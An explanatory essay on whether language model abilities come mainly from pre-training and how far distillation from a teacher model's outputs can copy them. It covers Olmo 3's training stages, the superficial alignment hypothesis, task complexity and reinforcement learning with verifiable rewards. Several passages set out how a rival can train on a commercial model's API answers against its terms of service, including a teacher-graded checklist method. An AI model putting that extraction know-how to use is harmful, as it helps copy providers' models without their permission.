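# Pre-training as the main source of language model capabilities, and the limits of distillation

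## How language models are trained and what distillation means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In pre-training, by far the longest stage of its development, the network is trained to predict text across trillions of words, mostly from the web. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems. Distillation is another way to give a model abilities, by training it (the student) on signals produced by a different model (the teacher). Laboratories have long used distillation to make small versions of their own large models that cost less to run. It became contentious once companies began selling access to their best models, because a competitor can buy access, collect the answers and train on them. In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of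 doing this.

How much a competitor gains by training on a model's answers depends on where the model's abilities come from. A common view is that most of them come from pre-training, so a copy trained on the model's answers will pick up its style but lack some of its ability. Testing that view requires precise definitions of the stages of training and of what a student model learns from its teacher.

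### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of a hundred thousand entries or more. At each position the network outputs a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

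Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. Over a text of T tokens, writing p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) for the probability of token t given everything before it, the average is:

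language-modelling loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower this loss. The model learns facts, grammar and arithmetic to the extent that they help it predict text, as the objective has no separate term for them.

### The stages of training and their sizes in Olmo 3

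Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the institute released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. The figures below are for the "Think" models, which write out their step-by-step working (a reasoning trace) before the final answer.

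| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | two runs of 100 billion, merged |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion | 45.2 billion |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of answers | 200,000 pairs of answers |
| Reinforcement learning (estimate) | 7–11 billion | 8–11 billion |

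Pre-training uses web pages, academic papers, code repositories and similar material. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but switches to a smaller, selected mixture, rich in mathematics, code, and questions with answers, with some sample instructions and reasoning traces. Despite its small size, this stage raised the 7B model's average score on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A further short run on long documents then increases the amount of text the model can process at once. The result is the base model, which has seen a few instructions but has been trained almost entirely on continuing documents.

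Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, about 2.3 million here, still with the next-token loss. The token count in the table covers two passes over the data, so the dataset contains about half that many tokens. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

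In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on text it has written itself, which is called on-policy training. The Olmo 3 model writes eight attempts at each problem, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if the final number matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the program discards the group because there is nothing to compare. When the reward comes from a check of correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ettinger and colleagues give no token total for this stage, but the 7B run had 1,400 steps of 64 problems with eight attempts each, or about 717,000 attempts. At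 the average lengths they report, that is roughly 7 to 11 billion tokens.

By this count, pre-training supplies about 97 per cent of the tokens that the 7B model trains on and about 94 per cent for the 32B model. This share is a poor guide to effort and an even worse guide to ability. Reinforcement learning tokens take a lot of computing because the model has to generate them first. The 32B run used about five times as much computing to generate attempts as to learn from them. After the first release, the team continued that run for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1. This extension alone took a little over a tenth of the processor time of the original pre-training.

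The boundaries between training stages are also partly a matter of convention. For the open model SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 8 trillion tokens as pre-training, 3.2 trillion as mid-training and 37.5 billion as post-training. That mid-training stage is about twenty times the size of Olmo 3's.

### Three forms of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others on compressing several models into one. The paper starts from the observation that a trained classifier also gives some probability to wrong answers, and that these small probabilities carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, a classifier might assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A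 student trained to match all the probabilities therefore learns which classes the teacher treats as similar, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number, which set the network's overall tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network produced when shown other digits.

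A language model is a classifier too, with the vocabulary as its list of classes, so the method carries over token by token. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the loss in its usual mixed form:

loss = (1 − α) × language-modelling loss + α × KL(q ‖ p)

q stands for the teacher's probabilities at a given position and p for the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens a of q(a) × log(q(a)/p(a)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows large when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher considers likely. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pre-training, and setting it to 1 makes the student learn only from the teacher. Some authors write the second term as a cross-entropy between teacher and student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that this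 cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change, so training gives the same result. Hinton and colleagues also divided the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax, which flattens the distribution and makes small differences among unlikely answers count for more. In what follows, "probability distillation" refers to all of this.

Output imitation is simpler. The teacher generates answers, and the student trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This is supervised fine-tuning on model-generated answers, and it is what most people now mean by distillation. The Interconnects newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would be the better term. Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained using output imitation, with example answers that came largely from two Chinese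 models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

In the remaining form of distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher scores them. The scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, so the student does not have to copy the teacher's text.

### A worked example

In this example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". For simplicity, each city name is a single token, and the probabilities below are invented. The last three columns show the direction and relative size of the change to the student's logits after one step of each form of distillation. For output imitation, the teacher has written "Canberra". For grading, the teacher gives 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for anything else, and the column shows the average effect over many attempts.

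| Next token | Student | Teacher | Output imitation | Probability distillation | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.210 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.150 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.045 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.015 |

The language-modelling loss on "Canberra" is −log 0.30, or 1.20. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.54. With α = 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.87.

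Output imitation pushes the student towards certainty about whichever token the teacher wrote, and it pushes just as hard towards "Sydney" on the 15 occasions in 100 when this teacher writes "Sydney". Averaged over a great many samples of the same sentence, the push would equal the one in the probability column. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but each sample carries only a little of it and is noisy, and a buyer of answers usually gets only one or a few samples at any position. Hinton and colleagues argued for soft targets on the same grounds, because each training case holds more information and the updates vary less from case to case.

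Grading has a different weakness. How strongly it reinforces "Canberra" depends on how often the student already writes that answer. If the student gave the right answer with a probability of one in a thousand, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts would contain it. The student would learn nothing from the other groups, because every attempt in them would score zero. Grading can make an answer more likely if the student sometimes produces it, but it can't supply an answer that the student never produces.

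### What a customer can do through an API

An outsider normally reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns the model's reply. That rules out full probability distillation. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier models increasingly expose only text, and Interconnects also notes that API models do not give users the information the method requires. Even a full set of probabilities would be awkward to use, because the standard loss compares teacher and student over a shared vocabulary, and two companies' models may not have one.

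Anyone who can pay for a teacher model's answers can use output imitation, although providers' terms of service have long forbidden it for building competing models. Having the teacher grade the student's work also requires access only to the teacher's text. Hong and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, as the student. For each problem, the teacher wrote four answers and compared them with eight attempts by the student. It used the comparison to write a weighted checklist of four to twelve criteria, then graded each attempt against the checklist.

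For the comparison with methods that use the teacher's probabilities, the teacher was a larger open model from the student's family. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the student averaged 15.6 per cent before training and the teacher averaged 56.5. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's average to 17.3, training on the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text raised it to 32.8, and the checklist raised it to 45.9. So a buyer who can get only the teacher's text is not always worse off than someone who has its weights. The gain may partly reflect ability the student already had, since its built-in reasoning mode was switched off. Grading also requires new calls to the teacher as the student changes, whereas a file of answers can be reused.

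### Two situations behind the word "student"

A laboratory that shrinks its own model has access to the model's weights, full output probabilities, vocabulary and original training text. It can therefore distil during pre-training, using the teacher's outputs as targets at every position in a huge corpus. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) calls this distillation pretraining and names Google's Gemma and Gemini families among the models made that way.

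A rival, by contrast, gathers its own corpus, pre-trains its own base model, and adds a comparatively small amount of the teacher's text late in training. If the resulting model is good, both its pre-training and the purchased text contributed, and separating their effects takes experiments. Both situations are called distillation, but success in the first is weak evidence about the second. Academic experiments complicate matters further because they mostly start from an open model that some company has already pre-trained at great expense, and the student's apparent cost leaves out that expense.

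### The argument to be tested

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@50 above 99 per cent. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@50 unchanged, it has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. This is called elicitation, because it brings out an existing ability. Training widens the model's reasoning boundary when it lets the model solve problems that it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

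The argument for the limits of distillation then runs as follows.

1. Most of a language model's capability comes from pre-training.
2. An outsider's distillation acts mainly after pre-training. "Mainly" matters here, because teacher-written text can enter earlier: OpenAI's models wrote some of the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data.
3. Training of that kind brings out ability that the base model already has and adds little of its own, a claim close to what researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis.

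Conclusion: a copy made from a model's outputs cannot rival its teacher unless the copier has done comparable pre-training.

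## What it means for a capability to come from pre-training

The claim that most of a language model's capability comes from pre-training can mean four different things. Writers often give evidence for one meaning and draw their conclusion from another.

| Reading | Claim |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Without pre-training, later training achieves little |
| Information | The pre-trained weights already hold most of the information a task requires |
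| Leverage | A given amount of effort improves a model more in pre-training than later |
| Compute | Pre-training takes most of the computing power |

The distillation argument depends mainly on the information reading, because the argument is about how much a limited amount of bought text can add to a model.

Necessity is the easiest of the four to establish. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted Olmo 3 7B to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The model scored 67.6 per cent when they started from pre-trained weights, but never above 1.1 per cent when they started from random weights. The three pre-trained models they tested without adaptation scored only 2.6 to 29.6 per cent. Since neither pre-training nor adaptation produces a high score alone, it makes little sense to ask what share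 of the 67.6 per cent pre-training supplied, just as it makes little sense to ask what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

A training stage's share of compute is also a poor guide to how much information it contributes. Olmo 3's mid-training was short but greatly improved the 7B model's mathematics scores, though it could only do so by building on earlier training.

Whether a capability depends on pre-training is a separate question from which stage of training offers the quickest gains. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season. The team then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and often gains more from that than from the next chassis. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, gives an example from his own team, which raised the average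 score of OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training alone. Lambert thinks post-training offers the quicker gains, though he still calls pre-training arguably the most important part of the process.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the information reading its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining," and that alignment, by which they meant training a model to act as an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

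LIMA tested this by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared answers from the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as that of Google's Bard or better in 58 per cent. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

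Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had an assistant model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the matching base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the assistant's token. With Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

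This measurement makes the base model look somewhat better than it is, because at every position the model continues the assistant's text rather than its own. In a 200-token answer, 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens where the base model would probably have chosen differently, and in a mathematical solution one such token can decide the result.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested a method, URIAL, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It puts a general instruction and three worked examples, totaling 1,011 tokens, before the user's question. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

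| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A prompt of about a thousand tokens worked as well as a full post-training run, at least by this measure and for the stronger base models. The same study found the open models weak at coding and mathematics whether they were prompted or fine-tuned, and it did not recommend URIAL as a replacement for fine-tuning in every case.

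### The objection that more training keeps helping

LIMA and URIAL both rest on judgements of which answer reads better. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) showed how badly such judgements can mislead. It compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's training set. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24 per cent of the time.

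They also fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The better base model stayed ahead at every training set size.

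Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into errors of format and errors of reasoning. Format errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. This undermines the idea that fine-tuning achieves all it can with a handful of examples. It does not show that fine-tuning created the reasoning, though, because the tests allowed only one attempt per problem. A model that once solved a problem on one attempt in five and now solves it on four in five would show the same decline in errors. Raghavendra and colleagues leave the question open, writing that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it.

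Their evidence on facts is more decisive. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. The base model answered 12 per cent of the two-step questions correctly before fine-tuning on the events and 37 per cent afterwards. A copy first trained on multi-step questions about older material went from 27 to 55 per cent. The model learned these facts after pre-training and could use them to answer questions it had not been trained on.

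*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its last layer alone, which produces the token scores. These changes gave the base model much of an aligned model's safe and polite behaviour, but it still fell short on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

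Lambert, in the Interconnects essay, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong but defends elicitation, the view that post-training extracts and amplifies what the base model can already do. He objects to the word "superficial" because training a base model on some mathematics problems can make it write out long reasoning and score higher on a range of tests, which he considers a change in behaviour well beyond style. So someone can believe that the ability was latent and still deny that bringing it out is minor.

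### Task complexity

These experiments could not settle the question because words like "knowledge", "capability" and "small" had no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these words with the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that does a task well enough.

In their scheme a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that scores an output for a given input. In the case of grade-school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" The function gives 1 to the output "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. The score of a program P is its expected result on an input drawn from p:

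score(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ], with x drawn from p

The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Here the program must be self-contained. To get 90 per cent of the problems right it would have to cope with English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program read the weights θ of a language model at no cost. The shortest program that reaches δ with this help has length C(T, δ | θ). It may need to contain only a few worked examples and a line of code that passes them to the model. The information that the model holds about the task is the saving:

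I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. The level δ matters a great deal, because a model may need only a very short program to reach 70 per cent on a task but a much longer one to reach 95. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "small" and instead plot program length against performance.

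No procedure can compute C in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. The team built three kinds of program, matching the kinds of evidence offered in earlier papers. Some contain a prompt, as in Lin and colleagues' work. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, as with LIMA. The rest contain a small set of extra weights to add to the model. Standard software libraries count as part of the machine, so they don't add to a program's length.

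The program contains prompts and training examples in compressed form, with the model itself as the compressor. A token to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so the compressed size of a text is the model's total language-modelling loss over its tokens, in bits. Text to which the model gives high probability therefore takes few bits.

### How little a pre-trained model needs

The experiment tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B checkpoints from the end of the first stage of training on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys rules such as "do not use commas". Translation was scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

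| Model and task | Unadapted | Adapted | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 29.6% or less | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 29.6% or less | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

On IFEval, all three models reached their best results with programs of little more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Pre-training each model used more than 20 terabytes of text.

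The most striking result is in the first row of the table, where a very short program raises the score from under 30 to 72 per cent. Prompts generally gave the best results at such short lengths, and the code that handles a prompt took about 3,700 bits by itself. If this program used a prompt, fewer than 100 bytes remained for the examples. That is too little to teach arithmetic, but enough to show a model that it should answer the question and stop. Base models often fail to do this, and Lin and colleagues saw them repeat the question or invent further ones. Part of the jump is therefore probably due to the unadapted score understating what the model can do. This supports the hypothesis, since the model needed only a correction of format to solve many of the problems.

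The second row partly supports the critics. A program nearly 280 times as long added 6.2 percentage points, and still longer programs brought little improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the remaining problems may need considerably more information. On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues were right that performance keeps rising with more data, but the early improvement still takes little information. Vergara-Browne's team also ran Chen and Perin's last-layer test on Olmo 3 7B, and it produced longer and less accurate programs than their own. They see no reason to count information as present in a model only when the last layer can reach it.

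Nobody has measured C(T, δ), the length without a model, for any of these tasks, which is a weakness in the framework. The team assumes that it is large. An upper limit follows from one of their own results, because a self-contained program could include the model. Olmo 3 32B's weights take up about 64 gigabytes, and compression saves a fifth, so the model can hold at most about 51 gigabytes of information about grade-school mathematics or anything else. The true figure could be far lower, because the definition ignores running time. Chess counts as a simple task under this definition, since a short program can play it perfectly by searching every possible continuation, although it would never finish. Grade-school mathematics in ordinary English is harder to reduce to a short search, so the assumption is reasonable there, though untested.

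### What later training changes

The second main finding is about how long a program it takes to get the best performance out of a model. For Olmo 3 7B at the end of its first stage, the best result on GSM8K took a program of 5 million bits (625 kilobytes), and the best result on IFEval took 25 million (about 3 megabytes). SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). With the post-trained models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to performance. The team describes pre-training as making strong performance accessible, and post-training as making it reachable with a short program.

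The program probably doesn't need to be as large as 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up almost exactly that much space at 16 bits each, so the program seems to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The fine-tuning data was far smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the compressed size of their largest training set, for mathematics, as 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes. A program that contained this data and repeated the training run would produce the same copy. Going from 30 million bits to 10,000 is still a reduction by a factor of about 3,000.

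Two other features of the comparison make it harder to tell how much of the change came from post-training. Both models' post-training data already included material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the finished models had in effect absorbed the programs. The team acknowledges this and added two other tasks to separate the effects, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval. The finished models had also been through mid-training, which must account for some of the change.

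SmolLM3's best scores also rose, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 on IFEval. No program tried on the earlier version reached the higher scores. A better program might have, since the measurements give only upper limits on program length. If no program could have, the later stages supplied information that the first stage had not.

### A limit on what a teacher's text can add

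The framework implies a limit on output imitation. The derivation below uses the definitions above, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not state it.

Let D be a set of answers bought from a teacher and θ the weights of the student's base model. Write L(D | θ) for the size of D in bits after compression with the student. One possible program holds the compressed answers, unpacks them, fine-tunes the student on them and then does the task. Its length is L(D | θ) + c, where c covers the code and settings and comes to a few thousand bits. If the fine-tuned student reaches level δ, this program is one of those over which the minimum runs, so

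C(T, δ | θ) ≤ L(D | θ) + c

If the student's base model needs more than L(D | θ) + c bits to reach δ, fine-tuning on D cannot get it there, however good the teacher was. The teacher's pre-training is not in the formula and can help the student only through the text in D.

The limit depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose the student can compress text to one bit per token, a figure chosen for illustration. A set as large as LIMA's 750,000 tokens could then add at most about 94 kilobytes. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, at roughly 23 billion tokens, could add almost 3 gigabytes. That is a fifth of the size of the 7B model's weights and hundreds of times what the same model needed for its best results on GSM8K and IFEval. The limit therefore constrains a small purchase, but on tasks like these, it will hardly affect a rival that collects billions of tokens.

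A model may gain far less than this limit allows. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, Yang (2026) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens, so that it could answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the text. Further training on the documents themselves made its answers worse. Yang then had GPT-4 Turbo write 455 million tokens of discussion about the people, places and ideas in the documents, and training on this text raised accuracy from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. The original documents contained the answers, but in a form from which the model learned poorly.

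Some of the bits may also carry information irrelevant to the capability, such as a teacher's phrasing that the student would not have predicted but that does not improve its mathematics. The formula also measures only information and does not account for computation. A student that practises against an automatic checker receives very few bits from outside, so the limit does not determine whether such practice can add ability.

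### Elicitation and acquisition

The opposite of elicitation is acquisition, in which training gives the model an ability it lacked. A short program can produce acquisition too, so its length alone doesn't prove elicitation. For example, a ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits to specify if every digit is equally likely. Anyone can add it to a model with a one-line prompt, which makes it trivial by the measure of task complexity. Yet a base model that has never seen the number would need some 10 billion guesses to have a fair chance of writing it, so by the test of repeated attempts, the prompt has given the model something new.

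This is because an answer that takes b bits to specify turns up about once in 2^b attempts. Twenty bits means about a million attempts, and even the shortest programs in the table above are thousands of bits long. Repeated sampling and task complexity therefore measure different things about a base model, so a result on one does not carry over to the other. Lambert also points out in the Interconnects essay that when training sets are drawn from the whole web, it is hard to know when a skill is new to a model, and often safer to assume that pre-training covered it.

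Yang states the premise most boldly in the same Stanford thesis, writing that "no amount of post-training" can bring out an ability that the model did not gain in pre-training. Taken literally, this is true by definition, since nothing can bring out an ability that is not there. The claim is informative only if it means that post-training cannot add a missing ability, and in that form "no amount" is too strong. Unlimited post-training could replace every weight in the model with those of a better one, and post-training on trillions of varied tokens would amount to a second pre-training.

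Yang infers that the ability to reason was already in the pre-trained weights, because 1,000 worked solutions were enough to make a model reason well. But the model in that experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. The result shows that by then the model needed little further training to bring out the ability, but not which earlier stage produced it.

The thesis also reports that Llama 3 8B learned the contents of 265 documents after its pre-training was over. GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge does not explain the gain, because accuracy also climbed steadily when a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote the discussions of the documents. Yang would class this as new knowledge and keep the word "capability" for a model's general skill at predicting text. He also calls the method continued pre-training, since it uses the ordinary next-token objective on documents.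 Under these definitions, the claim that capabilities come from pre-training still holds, but it excludes much of what a rival might want to take from a teacher model, and it allows the rival to take the rest through continued pre-training.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a small amount of later training can't make up for missing pre-training. Fine-tuning a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples, for instance, left it scoring near zero. What counts as "small" will vary with the task, from a few bits for a telephone number to perhaps gigabytes for a broad skill.

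Yang also concludes that effort put into pre-training improves a model most, which is the leverage reading. That does not follow even from the strong claim. If pre-training sets a ceiling, a developer whose model is far below it will gain more from post-training, and only a developer whose model is already close to it has to pre-train again.

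## Reinforcement learning as a second source of capability

If pre-training limits what a model can do, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the method most likely to exceed that limit. Training against an automatic checker can raise a model's scores several-fold, but the gain may come from new abilities or only from eliciting abilities the model already had.

### The training loop

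*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of RLVR on its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from its base model, without any supervised fine-tuning. The training loop was like Olmo 3's, but the model wrote 16 answers to each question instead of eight. Each round covered 512 questions, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did correct use of the tags that separate the reasoning from the answer. The program then turned each answer's reward r into an "advantage", A = (r − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question's 16 answers. Before the next round, it updated the model 16 times to favour answers with a positive advantage, with limits on how far the model could move.

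Suppose one answer in 16 is right and all 16 have the correct format. The right answer then has an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. With eight right answers, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The check covers only the final result, so an answer with one slip in the last line gets the same reward as gibberish.

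Over 10,400 training updates, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason at length without worked examples in post-training. It is weaker evidence that the ability came from reinforcement learning, because the base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues write that this text included a significant amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. The AIME scores are also pass@1, so they don't distinguish new ability from better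 elicitation of ability the base model already had.

### One in a hundred and one in a million

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one.

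| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.03% |

If a model succeeds on one attempt in a hundred, about one group of attempts in seven contains a success that training can reinforce. If training then raises the success rate to 60 per cent, pass@1 rises sixtyfold, but pass@256 rises only from 92 to 100 per cent. The reasoning boundary has hardly moved, so the training has elicited a capability the model already had.

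If a model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, practicing on the problem itself has almost no chance of helping. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, but spread them over some 200,000 questions, or roughly 26 attempts each. A question this hard had about one chance in 40,000 of being solved even once.

The model may still learn to solve hard problems by practising on easier ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "Multiplicative Barrier", in which the chance of getting a chain of reasoning right shrinks exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. It solves a five-step problem 3 per cent of the time, which is frequent enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raises its reliability to 80 per cent per step, it solves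 the 20-step problem 1.2 per cent of the time, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from under 0.03 per cent to 95 per cent.

In this example, training has only improved the model at single steps it could already do, yet the model has gained a new ability by the test of repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly claims that more reinforcement learning lets real models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. "Any amount" is too strong if taken literally, since a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will eventually solve it if it keeps trying, but few users would pay for that many attempts.

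### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions, giving both many attempts at each problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The paper also tested models on coding and on mathematics problems with images, but the starting models for those tests had already had some post-training.

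The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling.

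With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that led to correct answers on the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25.

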